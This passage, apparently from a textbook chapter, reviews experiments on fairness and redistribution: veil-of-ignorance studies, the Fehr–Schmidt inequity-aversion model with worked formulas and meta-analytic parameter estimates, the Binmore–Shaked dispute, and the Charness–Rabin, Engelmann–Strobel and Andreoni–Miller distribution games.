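### Redistribution before and after people know their income

*In Front of and Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Bjerk, 2016) addressed the same question in an experiment with UCLA students. They earned tokens by answering questions, at a rate of pay that varied at random. Each student proposed a fraction of everyone's earnings to pool and share equally, and the experimenter carried out one proposal drawn at random. In half of the sessions, students made their proposals before they knew anything about their earnings, and in the other half they made them afterwards.

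Students who did not yet know their earnings proposed to share 40% on average. Once they knew, almost 70% of proposals were to share everything or nothing. Over 70% of those with above-average earnings proposed no sharing, and almost 60% of those with below-average earnings proposed complete sharing. Bjerk infers that most of the support for redistribution behind the veil was insurance against low earnings.

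The inference has two weaknesses. First, people who want some redistribution out of fairness may still give in to self-interest once they know what it will cost them, so selfish proposals afterwards do not show that the earlier ones were selfish. Second, sharing insured students against low earnings without reducing total earnings, and they answered about as many questions correctly whether they made their proposals before or after answering. A cautious and selfish student with average prospects should therefore have proposed sharing everything, yet fewer than 10% of the proposals behind the veil were for full sharing. Some students may have proposed less for reasons unrelated to insurance, because they expected to do better than average or thought that people should keep part of what they earn.

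In a further version, students who already knew their earnings could exchange anonymous messages for five minutes. The share of proposals for no redistribution fell from almost 35% to about 15%, and the share for pooling exactly half rose from about 5% to more than 25%. In a related experiment, Bernasconi, Longo and Maggian, in *When merit breeds luck (or not)*, found that people made less selfish choices behind a veil that hid their relative income, and that attitudes to risk did not fully explain the difference.

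### Veil and spectator

In most comparisons, people behind a veil choose differently from impartial outsiders, which suggests that the veil does more than remove bias. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a questionnaire by Amiel and colleagues (2009) about Alfaland, an imaginary country whose five regions have different incomes. Some students compared income distributions as outside observers and others from behind a veil. The observers' answers fitted the transfer principle more often, except among students in Israel.

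Bosmans and Schokkaert (2004) asked students about two firms that would each hire 100 graduates into three kinds of job with different pay. Observers and people behind the veil again gave significantly different patterns of answers. Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism depends on the person behind the veil obeying the axioms of expected utility, which require, roughly, that people weigh each outcome by its probability and rank gambles consistently. Only 10% to 13% of the students gave answers that fitted these axioms.

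These studies used hypothetical questions, but Traub and colleagues (2009) paid their participants. Students in Hannover ranked 12 income distributions among five people, either behind a veil or as spectators. One option was (0, 30, 40, 125, 125), with incomes in thousands. Its average is 64, but both groups on average ranked it below an equal income of 30 for everyone. Spectators scored it slightly higher (4.0 against 3.4), as one would expect if people behind the veil object to the zero partly because they fear getting it. Spectators also followed the transfer principle slightly more often, in 62% of comparisons against 58%. People behind the veil were therefore not uniformly more or less egalitarian than spectators.

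The difference between the positions was large for questions about health. Pinto-Prades and Abellán-Perpiñán (2005) interviewed 300 people from the Barcelona area. In one version, respondents acted as decision-makers who weighed the number of patients treated against the severity of their illness. In the other, they valued states of health from behind a veil. The decision-makers gave more importance to preventing deaths. A likely explanation is that a decision-maker knows somebody will die, while behind the veil one death among a thousand patients is a personal risk of one in a thousand, and people accept risks of that size for modest benefits.

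Neither spectators nor people choosing behind a veil are obviously better placed to judge fairness. Spectators have no fear for themselves, which is an advantage if fear distorts judgement, but they may think too little about how bad it would be to be worst off. An experimenter who wants to know what people consider fair cannot treat choices behind a veil as a neutral substitute for asking them directly.

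### When the veil favors the greater number

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) found in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* that the veil can push people towards utilitarian answers. In seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, some people first considered what they would want if they were equally likely to be anyone affected by a dilemma, then judged the ordinary version. They were more willing than people who had not done this exercise to sacrifice one person to save several in a philosophical and a medical dilemma. They were also more willing to give real money to the more effective of two charities and to support a policy that self-driving cars should save the greater number.

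The dilemmas have a different structure from the experiments in which the veil increased transfers to the poor, which could explain why the results seem to conflict. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth off a footbridge into its path. A person with an equal chance of being any of the six has a five-in-six chance of dying if nobody pushes and a one-in-six chance if somebody does. Maximin ranks the two options equally because the worst outcome of each is death. Caution and concern for the total are both reasons to push. In Hörisch's budget, they conflict because protecting the worse position reduces the total.

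The comparison groups differ as well. Hörisch compared the veil with the position of a dictator who could keep the money, so the veil moved people away from self-interest. Huang and colleagues mostly compared it with the judgement of an outsider, who may refuse to sacrifice anyone even to save more lives. Their result therefore fits the Barcelona finding that outsiders give more weight to deaths than people behind the veil. Whether the veil improves the outsider's judgement is a moral question. Someone who thinks it wrong to use one person to save others can object that giving everyone an equal chance of being the victim is not the same as getting the victim's consent.

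### Equal chances and equal outcomes

An equal-chance veil always gives people equal prospects, which economists call ex ante equality, but it doesn't guarantee equal results, or ex post equality. In Hörisch's experiment, both students have an even chance of getting the €12 even if nobody moves any money. A participant who cares only about equal chances therefore has no reason to move more than they would in the gamble, while one who wants people to end up equal does. Abásolo and Tsuchiya note more generally that an evaluation of future welfare may depend on how prospects are distributed among people and not only on their sum.

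Lottery tickets for a single prize separate the two more clearly. Suppose there are 20 tickets, Ann already holds 7 and Ben 3, and a spectator must hand out the other 10. Giving 3 to Ann and 7 to Ben leaves them with 10 each and so with equal chances. Now suppose the spectator learns, before handing out the 10, that the winning ticket is among them. The tickets Ann and Ben already hold are worthless, so the same division would give Ben a 70% chance, and equal chances now require 5 tickets each. But judged before the spectator learned this, an even split gives Ann 12 of the 20 tickets, a 60% chance. No division of the 10 gives equal chances both before and after the spectator learns where the winning ticket is.

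If only final well-being matters, every division of the chances is equally good, because one of the two people always wins the same prize. The total-welfare, priority and equality views all agree on this if the prize is worth the same to both people and their lives are otherwise equal. A prioritarian can instead apply the function g to each person's expected well-being, which favors equal chances. For example, if the prize is worth 10 and g is the square root, equal chances give expected levels of (5, 5) and a total score of 4.47, while chances of 60% and 40% give (6, 4) and a score of 4.45. Kariv and Zame's assumption rules out any such preference, because it implies that if it makes no difference whether Ann or Ben wins, a coin toss between them cannot be better than giving one of them the prize.

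Real choices show that many people care about both kinds of equality. In *Justice Under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2016) found that almost all spectators divided resources equally when the results were certain, but disagreed widely about what was just when some recipients faced uncertainty. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni and colleagues (2020) studied reversals like the one in the ticket example. Participants most often chose the ex ante fair division when deciding before the uncertainty was resolved, and switched to the ex post fair division when deciding afterwards.

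Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people who abandon a plan they thought fair when they made it are being inconsistent. They asked participants to plan for what might happen later and offered them the chance to commit in advance. The answers suggested that the most common attitude was a stable preference for a simple rule, which people apply to the situation as it stands when they choose. In the ticket example, such a person gives Ben 7 tickets before the news and 5 after it, and can foresee the change without regarding either decision as a mistake.

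## The Fehr–Schmidt model of inequity aversion

In most economic experiments, unlike those that use a veil or spectators, participants know their own place in the distribution. Many will give up money to change the gap between themselves and someone else, for example by rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game. To account for such choices, *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) proposed a formula in which people care about their own money but dislike being behind others and, to a lesser degree, being ahead of them. This model became the most cited of its kind.

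### The formula

Suppose Ann receives x and Ben receives y. Ann's utility is

x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The first term is Ann's own money. When Ben receives more than she does, the α term subtracts α for every unit of the difference. When she receives more, the β term subtracts β for every unit. If α is 1, β is 0.25 and Ann receives 10, her utility is 10 when Ben also receives 10, 6 when he receives 14, and 9 when he receives 6.

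In a larger group, Ann compares herself with each of the others and averages the penalties. Gaps between Ben and Carol do not trouble her, so Fehr and Schmidt call this inequity aversion "self-centered".

The parameters α and β determine when Ann would give up money to narrow the gap between her payoff and Ben's. When Ann is ahead, giving Ben a dollar costs her a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so she is indifferent if β is 0.5. If β were 1, she would be willing to throw away a dollar just to shrink her lead. Fehr and Schmidt thought this implausible and required β to be below 1. When Ann is behind, she will pay a dollar to reduce Ben's payoff if he loses more than (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $2 when α is 1 and $1.25 when α is 4.

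Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that β is never negative and never larger than α. They knew that some people enjoy being ahead, but showed that such people would hardly change the outcome of the games in their paper. Their evidence that being behind hurts more than being ahead came from a study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), in which participants ranked pairs of payoffs for themselves and another person.

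### Refusing an offer and giving money away

Let the sum in an ultimatum game be 1, and let the proposer offer a share s below one half. A responder who accepts has s, the proposer has 1 − s, and the gap is 1 − 2s. A rejection leaves both with nothing, and so with a utility of 0. The responder therefore rejects if

s − α(1 − 2s) < 0, which is the same as s < α/(1 + 2α).

A responder with an α of one third refuses offers below 20%, and one with an α of 0.75 refuses offers below 30%. The threshold rises with α but never reaches one half. No responder in the model refuses an offer of half or more, because the value of the money outweighs any dislike of being ahead.

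A dictator who gives away s, up to one half, has a utility of

(1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) − (1 − 2β)s.

This falls as s rises if β is below 0.5, and rises if β is above 0.5. A dictator never gains by giving more than half, since that costs money and puts the dictator behind. The model thus predicts that every dictator gives either half or nothing, except one with a β of exactly 0.5, who is indifferent between all gifts up to half.

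Many real dictators give an amount between nothing and half, which the model does not predict. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20% gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. In another, about 40% gave nothing, 40% gave half and 20% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged the failure and attributed it to the formula being linear. If a dictator dislikes each unit of advantage over the other player equally, one who wants to give away the first unit will want to keep giving until both have the same amount.

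A penalty that grows faster as the lead grows would fix this. A dictator whose penalty is half the square of the gap, for instance, gives 25%. But with a squared penalty alone, nobody would give exactly half, because the penalty for a tiny lead is almost zero. To match both the even splits and the smaller gifts, the penalty needs a linear part and a curved part, which adds another parameter to estimate.

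### One mix of people for several games

Fehr and Schmidt wanted their formula to explain both fair offers and very unequal outcomes under competition, using the same mix of selfish and inequity-averse people. In the ultimatum experiments they collected, 60% to 80% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and only 3% were below 20%, though offers vary between societies. But when nine proposers competed for a single responder, in an experiment that Roth and colleagues (1991) ran in four countries, the responder was getting almost everything after five or six rounds. The table shows the mix Fehr and Schmidt assumed and what it implies.

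| Share of people | α | β | Smallest share accepted | Best ultimatum offer | Gift as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | any | 33% | nothing |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% | 44% | nothing |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 33% | 50% | half |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 44% | 50% | half |

Fehr and Schmidt chose the values of α to fit the offers that responders had refused, and the values of β to fit the offers that proposers had made. Even a selfish proposer may make a generous offer, because low offers are more likely to be refused. Offering a third gives the proposer a 90% chance of keeping two thirds, for an expected share of 0.60, compared with 0.45 from offering a quarter and 0.56 from offering 44%. Only an even split, which about 40% of proposers offered, points to a β above 0.5.

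The same people behave quite differently when proposers compete. A proposer cannot prevent inequality by bidding low, because somebody else will win. Bidding slightly more gives the proposer a chance to earn some money and end up ahead of the other proposers. Proposers therefore raise their bids to the whole sum, whatever the values of α and β.

Fehr and Schmidt applied the same reasoning to public-good games, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common project. Suppose there are four players and each unit contributed pays 0.4 to every player. A contributor loses a net 0.6 per unit, so nobody with a β below 0.6 contributes. One such player is enough to deter the others, because they would fall behind that player if they contributed. Under the assumed mix of players, only 2.6% of groups consist entirely of people with a β of 0.6. Across the experiments they reviewed, 73%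 of participants contributed nothing in the final round.

When players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, about 80% contributed everything. Free-riders earn more than contributors, and someone with a high α will pay to reduce their earnings. Selfish players who expect this are better off contributing. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that 61% of randomly drawn groups of four would contain enough people willing to punish, either one person with an α of 4 or two with an α of 1.

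Bolton and Ockenfels published a rival theory in 2000 in which people compare their own payoff only with the group's average. If Ann has 6 and the others have 2 and 10, she is at the average, so the inequality doesn't bother her. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, she loses 2α for the person above her and 2β for the person below. Fehr and Schmidt objected that comparison with the average cannot explain whom people punish. A contributor who is below the average because of one free-rider could close the gap just as well by punishing a fellow contributor, but in the experiment people mostly punished free-riders. In other models, people care about the lowest payoff and the total.

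### How large the two parameters are

The 1999 values were assumptions that fitted earlier results. Researchers have since estimated α and β directly. In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) combined 289 of these estimates from 40 articles and gave more weight to the more precise ones. They put the mean α at 0.467 (with a 95% probability that it lies between 0.302 and 0.642) and the mean β at 0.331 (between 0.266 and 0.396). An earlier draft, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), used 85 estimates and found similar means of 0.426 and 0.290.

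An α of 0.467 gives a rejection threshold of 0.467/1.934, or about 24%. The limits of the interval correspond to thresholds of 19% and 28%. A β of 0.331 is well below the 0.5 at which a dictator would share.

This typical responder does not represent a real group well, because the threshold rises more and more slowly as α grows. A few people with a very high α therefore raise the average α much more than the average threshold. In the 1999 mix, the mean α of 0.85 implies a threshold of 31%, but the average threshold, weighted across the four types, is only 22%, and nearly a third of the people accept any offer.

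The estimates vary widely. The unweighted median α is only 0.12, and 57 of the 145 estimates are zero or negative. A person with a negative α likes it when someone who is already ahead of them gets more. In one of the studies, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) found three types of participants, with an α of about −0.16, −0.07 and 0.44. The third type, which disliked being behind, made up 12% of participants.

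Nunnari and Pozzi found that α exceeded β in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates they could compare, so the assumption that being behind hurts more than being ahead fails more often than it holds. The two parameters were also uncorrelated. The average estimates give the assumption only uncertain support. Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence that researchers had suppressed unwelcome results, but when they corrected for that possibility, the average α fell to 0.340 and the average β rose to 0.400.

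Part of the variation in the estimates comes from the task. Estimates of α are larger in games where players respond to one another than in tasks where one person decides how to divide money, while estimates of β are smaller. If α measured only a dislike of being behind, it should not depend on whether the other player had caused the gap.

### The dispute over the 1999 evidence

Some economists thought the original evidence had been oversold. Shaked argued this in a pamphlet he e-mailed to more than 300 game theorists in 2005. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used research on inequity aversion as a case study of why experimenters should raise their standards. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, answered their main charges.

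Binmore and Shaked objected that the ultimatum results do not single out one distribution of α and β. Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had never claimed they did. They had asked only whether one plausible distribution could fit several games, and had called the test crude. This is a fair answer to the charge of overclaiming, but the freedom to choose among many distributions limits what the fit can prove, because it raises the chance of finding one that also fits the other games.

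The critics also pointed out that a model of purely selfish players predicts the results of the market games and of public-good games without punishment just as well. Fehr and Schmidt agreed, but thought their own model had the advantage of explaining why people who turn down unfair offers elsewhere behave selfishly in these games.

That leaves the public-good game with punishment as an important test. Binmore and Shaked complained that Fehr and Schmidt had used the results of groups that stayed together for this test, which contributed more than groups whose members kept changing. Fehr and Schmidt answered that if a group has enough punishers, their theory allows any level of contributions, so lower contributions would not have contradicted it. But that also means the high contributions do little to confirm it. Elsewhere in the same reply, they argue that a theory "that is consistent with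 any outcome explains nothing", and on that ground they reject Binmore and Shaked's alternative, in which an experiment's framing triggers one of many social norms.

The remaining criticism was that Fehr and Schmidt changed the parameters to suit new data. In three later papers on contracts, they assumed that 60% of people are selfish and that 40% have an α of 2 and a β of 0.6. They explained that using four types would have made the mathematics very tedious, and that they had used the same two types in all three papers.

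However, the simplified mix gives selfish proposers no clear reason to avoid tiny offers, which hardly anyone makes in real ultimatum games. Everyone in the mix accepts 40%, so a selfish proposer who offers that much keeps 60% of the money. A proposer who offers almost nothing has a 60% chance of keeping nearly everything, so they also keep about 60% on average.

Eckel and Gintis (2009) also replied, in *Blaming the Messenger*, calling the critique deeply flawed. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked insisted that neither reply had disputed any of their facts. By then the two sides agreed that many people care about other people's payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt also conceded that inequity aversion does not fully describe this concern, but defended the model as a simple tool for predicting averages.

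### The same person in different games

A model can predict averages correctly and still be wrong about individuals, so Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had the same students play four games for sums of around £20, without telling them any results until the end. The researchers could work out both of the model's parameters for 61 students.

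They calculated α from the lowest ultimatum offer that a student would accept. For β, students repeatedly chose either £20 for themselves and nothing for the other person, or an equal payoff for both. If a student is indifferent between (20, 0) and (11, 11), then 20 − 20β = 11, so β is 0.45.

Blanco and colleagues then used these numbers to predict choices in the other games. In their public-good game, contributing £1 returned £0.70 to each of the two players, so the model predicts that a student with a β below 0.3 would contribute nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, one student moved first. If that student cooperated, the second could cooperate too, giving each £14, or defect, getting £17 and leaving the first with £7. The second student does better by defecting if 17 − 10β exceeds 14, which again means a β below 0.3.

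| Predicted choice | Students predicted to make it | Students who made it | Share among those predicted | Share among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game (β above 0.5) | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing (β below 0.3) | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Defect after the other cooperates (β below 0.3) | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover (α below 0.52) | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |

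In three of the four rows, the predicted number of students differs from the actual number by no more than chance could explain. But the model mostly failed to predict which students they would be. For example, students with a low α were no more likely than others to cooperate as first movers. The exception is defection after the other player has cooperated, where the predicted total was far off but the model predicted who would defect with some success (p = 0.055).

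The test is stricter in some rows than in others. Someone with a β below 0.5 may still offer half because they fear rejection, and the prediction for first movers assumes that students knew how common a high β was. For 20 students, however, the model predicts no contribution whatever their beliefs, and 13 of them contributed.

Students who repaid cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also made higher ultimatum offers and contributed more to the public good, so their choices were not random. Blanco and colleagues concluded that several motives influence behaviour in these games, and that the formula can reproduce the average effect of each even though the same person does not tend to have them all.

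Yang, Onderstal and Schram (2016) found in *Inequity aversion revisited* that the model predicted individual choices better than earlier work had suggested, whether the stakes were high or low. It was much less successful when participants could reward or punish what others had done. They infer that estimates from such games are biased because they mix a dislike of unequal payoffs with a wish to repay kind or unkind behavior. This bias would also explain why Nunnari and Pozzi found larger values of α in games than in individual decisions.

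### What makes responders refuse

In the ultimatum game, from which Blanco and colleagues estimated α, responders may refuse an unequal offer because they dislike inequality or because they blame the proposer. In an experiment that Fehr and Schmidt describe, Blount (1995) separated these motives by letting a random device make some of the offers. Some responders still refused unequal offers from the device, but responders demanded significantly more when the proposer had chosen the offer. Fehr and Schmidt accepted that α may partly reflect a reaction to the proposer's intentions.

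A moral principle could be a further reason to refuse an offer. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) adds to the Fehr–Schmidt formula a concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. A person with this concern gives weight κ to the payoff they would get from playing against a copy of themselves, and 1 − κ to the money they actually earn. Players choose both an offer and a lowest acceptable share before they know their role, so anyone who demands more than they offer would get nothing from playing against their copy.

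Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe prove that in this model a person refuses positive offers if and only if α is above zero. Moral concern alone never leads to a refusal, though it can make someone with α above zero refuse larger offers. The reason is easiest to see for a responder who demands no more than they would offer, assuming that money is equally valuable at every level and that the players' payoffs are compared after each outcome. Refusing an offer then changes nothing in the imagined meeting with the copy, while the money at stake has a weight of only 1 − κ. The threshold becomes α/(1 − κ + 2α). With an α of 0.467, it rises from 24% to 29% as κ goes from 0 to 0.3, but with an α of zero it stays at zero.

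They also estimated the model on data from an earlier experiment and found two types of people who refuse low offers. One type gives nothing as a dictator, and the other gives a substantial share. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the responder is fair-minded. The proof does not rule out a wish to punish unkindness, because the model does not include the proposer's intentions. Blount's results suggest that this wish matters.

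### Why inequity aversion is not egalitarianism

Suppose that Ann and Ben both have the average parameters, and compare payoffs of (5, 5) with (6, 10), where Ann's payoff comes first. Ann's utility from the unequal payoffs is 6 − 0.467 × 4, or 4.13, so she prefers (5, 5). Ben's is 10 − 0.331 × 4, or 8.68, so he prefers (6, 10). If they swapped positions, Ann would prefer the unequal payoffs and Ben the equal ones. The Fehr–Schmidt formula describes how a stakeholder feels about a gap, whereas the equality view is a claim about which distribution is better and, like any ethical view, ranks the two the same way whoever is poorer.

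The sum of the two utilities is 12.81 for (6, 10) and 10 for (5, 5). Someone who wants to maximize the sum therefore chooses (6, 10), the distribution Ann would reject, even though the sum fully counts her displeasure.

It is difficult for each of the ethical views to settle whether dislike of inequality should count as a loss of well-being. If money alone measures how well Ann and Ben are doing, a move from (6, 10) to (5, 5) is levelling down, and only a strong egalitarian could favor it. If dislike of the gap makes Ann's life go worse, their well-being is (4.13, 8.68) before the move and (5, 5) after. The move then helps the worse-off person, so maximin recommends it, but square-root priority still does not.

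Counting envy and guilt can also make a utilitarian look like an egalitarian. The two utilities add up to the total money minus (α + β) times the gap, which is the formula for the equality view with k at about 0.8. The utilitarian subtracts for the gap because people mind it, while the egalitarian would object to it even in Parfit's Divided World, where nobody can feel envy or guilt.

The difference is especially clear for spectators. Suppose a spectator receives a fixed 20 and must give two strangers either (0, 12) or (4, 4). If the spectator compares their own payoff with each stranger's, the gaps add up to 28 in the first case and 32 in the second, so the formula predicts that they will choose (0, 12). It also predicts that they will be indifferent between (0, 12) and (6, 6), though Cettolin and Riedl found that almost all spectators divide equally when the results are certain. If the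 spectator does not compare themselves with the strangers, the formula predicts that they will be indifferent among all divisions.

Ordinary people seem to draw a similar distinction between envy and fairness. In *It's not fair*, Shaw and Choshen-Hillel (2017) asked participants to interpret an invented alien species' reactions to unequal shares. When the aliens objected only to getting less than others, participants attributed this to envy. They were more likely to see a concern for fairness when the aliens objected only to getting more. On that view, β is closer to a moral attitude than α is, but it still measures only how much people will pay to reduce their own lead.

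## Choices between a smaller gap, a higher minimum and a larger total

In many of the games that economists use as evidence of inequity aversion, participants can be generous only in ways that also shrink a gap. *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) gives the example of a participant who receives the middle payoff and chooses between (9, 8, 4) and (8, 8, 8). The second option has smaller gaps, but it also has a higher minimum (8 rather than 4) and a larger total (24 rather than 21), so any of the three concerns could explain choosing it. Adding a third option, (11, 10, 9), separates these explanations. It has the highest minimum, the largest total and the most money for the participant, so only a dislike of gaps could explain choosing (8, 8, 8) over it.

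### Charness and Rabin's simple games

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, ran 29 short games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. If Ann receives x and Ben receives y, their formula gives Ann a utility of

(1 − w)x + wy,

where w is the weight she puts on Ben's payoff. The weight can differ depending on whether she is ahead or behind, and it falls if Ben has behaved unfairly. The Fehr–Schmidt formula is the special case in which w equals β when Ann is ahead and −α when she is behind. Charness and Rabin proposed that w is positive in both positions but larger when she is ahead. Ann would then want Ben to have more even if he was already richer. They called this pattern social-welfare preferences.

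In the games below, one person chose and the other had no say. The chooser's payoff comes first.

| Options | Choosers | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (400, 750) | 26 | 31% | 69% |
| (400, 400) or (375, 750) | 80 | 51% | 49% |
| (600, 300) or (500, 700) | 36 | 67% | 33% |
| (700, 200) or (600, 600) | 22 | 27% | 73% |
| (200, 800) or (0, 0) | 36 | 100% | 0% |

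Nearly a third of choosers kept the other person at 400 when letting them have 750 would have cost nothing. But about half gave the other person 750 even when doing so cost 25 and put the chooser well behind. Nobody with a positive α would do that. People were also more willing to help someone poorer. Paying 100 gave the other person 400 more in the third and fourth games, but 73% paid when it made their payoffs equal and only 33% when it put the chooser behind.

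Someone who picks (400, 400) over (375, 750) may only want the extra 25. Charness and Rabin therefore also let a third person choose, whose own payoff was fixed at an undisclosed amount. Of 24 people in this position, 46% chose (400, 400) over (375, 750). Of another 22, 82% chose (400, 400) over (0, 1200). Charness and Rabin describe such impartial judgements with the formula

δ × (the lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) × (the total),

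where δ lies between 0 and 1. In the first choice, equality raises the minimum by 25 and lowers the total by 325, so it wins only if δ is above 0.93. In the second, it raises the minimum by 400 and lowers the total by 400, so a δ above 0.5 is enough. Nearly half of the first group were therefore willing to lose 13 units of total income for each unit that the poorer person gained. The formula isn't the only way to read these answers. A square-root prioritarian would pick the unequal option in the first choice and the equal one in the second, and so would someone who subtracts half the gap from the total.

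Across all the two-person games in which only one player chose, social-welfare preferences could accommodate 97% of decisions and inequity aversion 75%. Much of that success comes from allowing more than one choice in some games. The figures fall to 87% and 46% when only choices for which a theory makes a single prediction are counted. Charness and Rabin's best estimate of w was 0.42 when the chooser was ahead and very close to zero when the chooser was behind, so the average participant cared about people who had less than they did and was indifferent to those who had more.

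Participants' choices also depended on what the other player had done. When that player had passed up an equal split of (550, 550) and left the chooser to pick between (400, 400) and (375, 750), the share who paid 25 to help fell from 48% to 7% in Barcelona and from 50% to 18% in Berkeley. Few participants paid to punish selfish players, but many stopped making sacrifices for them, which Charness and Rabin call concern withdrawal.

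### Three options at a time

In Engelmann and Strobel's games, only the decider had a move. Students at Humboldt University in Berlin each chose one of three ways to divide money among three people, and the decider's own payoff was usually the same in all three. The table shows four of the games, each with 30 students, with payoffs in German marks and the decider's payoff listed second.

| Decider's position | Payoffs | Total | Minimum | Option favored by | Chosen by |
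|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | (14, 4, 5) | 23 | 4 | largest total | 60% |
| | (11, 4, 6) | 21 | 4 | | 7% |
| | (8, 4, 7) | 19 | 4 | inequity aversion | 33% |
| | | | | | |
| Richest | (11, 12, 2) | 25 | 2 | largest total, inequity aversion | 27% |
| | (8, 12, 3) | 23 | 3 | | 20% |
| | (5, 12, 4) | 21 | 4 | maximin | 53% |
| | | | | | |
| Middle | (21, 9, 3) | 33 | 3 | largest total | 40% |
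| | (17, 9, 4) | 30 | 4 | | 23% |
| | (13, 9, 5) | 27 | 5 | maximin, inequity aversion | 37% |
| | | | | | |
| Middle | (16, 8, 5) | 29 | 5 | largest total, maximin | 70% |
| | (13, 8, 3) | 24 | 3 | Bolton–Ockenfels | 27% |
| | (10, 8, 1) | 19 | 1 | Fehr–Schmidt | 3% |

The Fehr–Schmidt and Bolton–Ockenfels theories make the same predictions in the first three games. In the last, Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies that the decider will take 4 marks from the poorest person to take 6 from the richest, because in the formula being behind hurts more than being ahead. Only one student in 30 did so.

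In the game with the rich decider, self-centered inequity aversion conflicts with concern for the poor. The decider's gaps to the other two people add up to 11 in (11, 12, 2) and 15 in (5, 12, 4), so a decider with this aversion would prefer the first, which leaves the poorest person with 2. Most students chose the second, which gives the poorest person 4. A prioritarian who applies Atkinson's function to these payoffs would make the same choice with a parameter above about 1.8.

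When the decider is the poorest, the minimum is 4 in every option. The most equal option, (8, 4, 7), also raises the second-poorest person from 5 to 7, so leximin favors it, as does a prioritarian with a parameter above about 3. The one-third of students who chose it may have been thinking of that person and not of their own distance from the richest. Both sides in the later debate nonetheless took the game to set only total income against inequity aversion.

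Engelmann and Strobel pooled the data from their games to estimate what made students choose an option. Each extra mark for the poorest person raised the odds of choosing an option by about 49%, and each extra mark of total income raised them by 11% to 23%, depending on the specification. The inequity measures added little once the model included the minimum and the total. Students chose without knowing which of the three positions they would hold, which might have made them more concerned with the total. But when Engelmann and Strobel assigned positions in advance in two of the games, the number choosing the largest total fell by only a sixth, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

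### Economics students and other people

Engelmann and Strobel ended by suggesting that unselfish participants might be "just better economists" rather than fairer than economists assume. Their participants were attending introductory economics lectures, so Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, repeated two of the games with other groups. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share who chose the largest total and the second is the share who chose the most equal option.

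| Group | People | Decider in the middle | Decider poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students, Berlin | 30 per game | 40% / 37% | 60% / 33% |
| Economics students, Munich | 109 | 66% / 23% | 58% / 28% |
| Economics students, Zurich | 58 | 53% / 31% | 53% / 31% |
| Other students, Munich | 83 | 27% / 58% | 25% / 54% |
| Other students and employees, Zurich | 162 | 38% / 48% | 33% / 52% |

The "decider in the middle" column refers to the game in which the options run from (21, 9, 3) to (13, 9, 5). The most equal option takes four marks from the richest person for each mark the poorest gains, and it lowers the total by 18%. Most economics students in Munich and Zurich turned it down, but it was the most common choice among the other participants.

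The Zurich group of non-economists included 62 employees of banks and other financial firms, none of whom had been to college. They made very similar choices to the law and medical students. In the combined data, Fehr and colleagues found that studying economics lowered the probability of choosing the most equal option by about 25 percentage points, and that women were about 10 points more likely than men to choose it. Political attitudes made almost no difference. An earlier reply by Fehr and Schmidt, *The Role of Equality, Efficiency, and Rawlsian Motives in Social Preferences*, reports that academics from various disciplines and senior citizens also valued equality much more than the total.

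These results show that economics students' choices can't be generalized to the public, but they don't explain the difference. People who care about total income may be more likely to study economics, or the first semester may teach students to care about it. Between a quarter and two fifths of the non-economists in the table also chose the largest total.

Fehr and colleagues also criticized the pooled estimates. The sum of payoffs, the decider's own payoff and the two inequity terms are linearly dependent, so the analyst has to leave one out. Engelmann and Strobel left out the decider's payoff in one specification. Leaving out the term for being ahead instead makes the effect of total income statistically insignificant.

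Another weakness of a short menu is that the designer decides how much of the total people must give up for more equality. Hong, Ding and Yao (2010) describe a dispute over this in *Too Costly to Correct*. Bolton and Ockenfels found in a voting game that inequality mattered more to people than the total, but Engelmann and Strobel (2006) objected that the two options differed a lot in inequality and only a little in total. An experimenter can avoid such disputes by varying how much of the total people must give up and observing how each person's choices change.

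### What the shape of a budget choice shows

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and another student. Each student made eight or eleven decisions, in which a token could be worth up to four times as much to one person as to the other. The study tested whether each student's choices satisfied a consistency condition called the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Roughly, a student who chooses division A when B is also possible must not later choose B when A is possible with tokens left over. All but three students satisfied the condition or came very close.

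Andreoni and Miller summarized the choices with the function

(a × x^ρ + (1 − a) × y^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where x is the chooser's payoff, y is the other person's, a is the weight the chooser puts on their own payoff, and ρ sets the curvature. For a spectator who gives two strangers equal weight, this ranks divisions exactly as Atkinson's function over income does, with e = 1 − ρ. At ρ = 1 the function is straight and only the total matters. As ρ falls, it bends more and more sharply, until it becomes maximin.

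Suppose that such a spectator has a budget of 20, and that each unit for the poorer person costs the richer person four.

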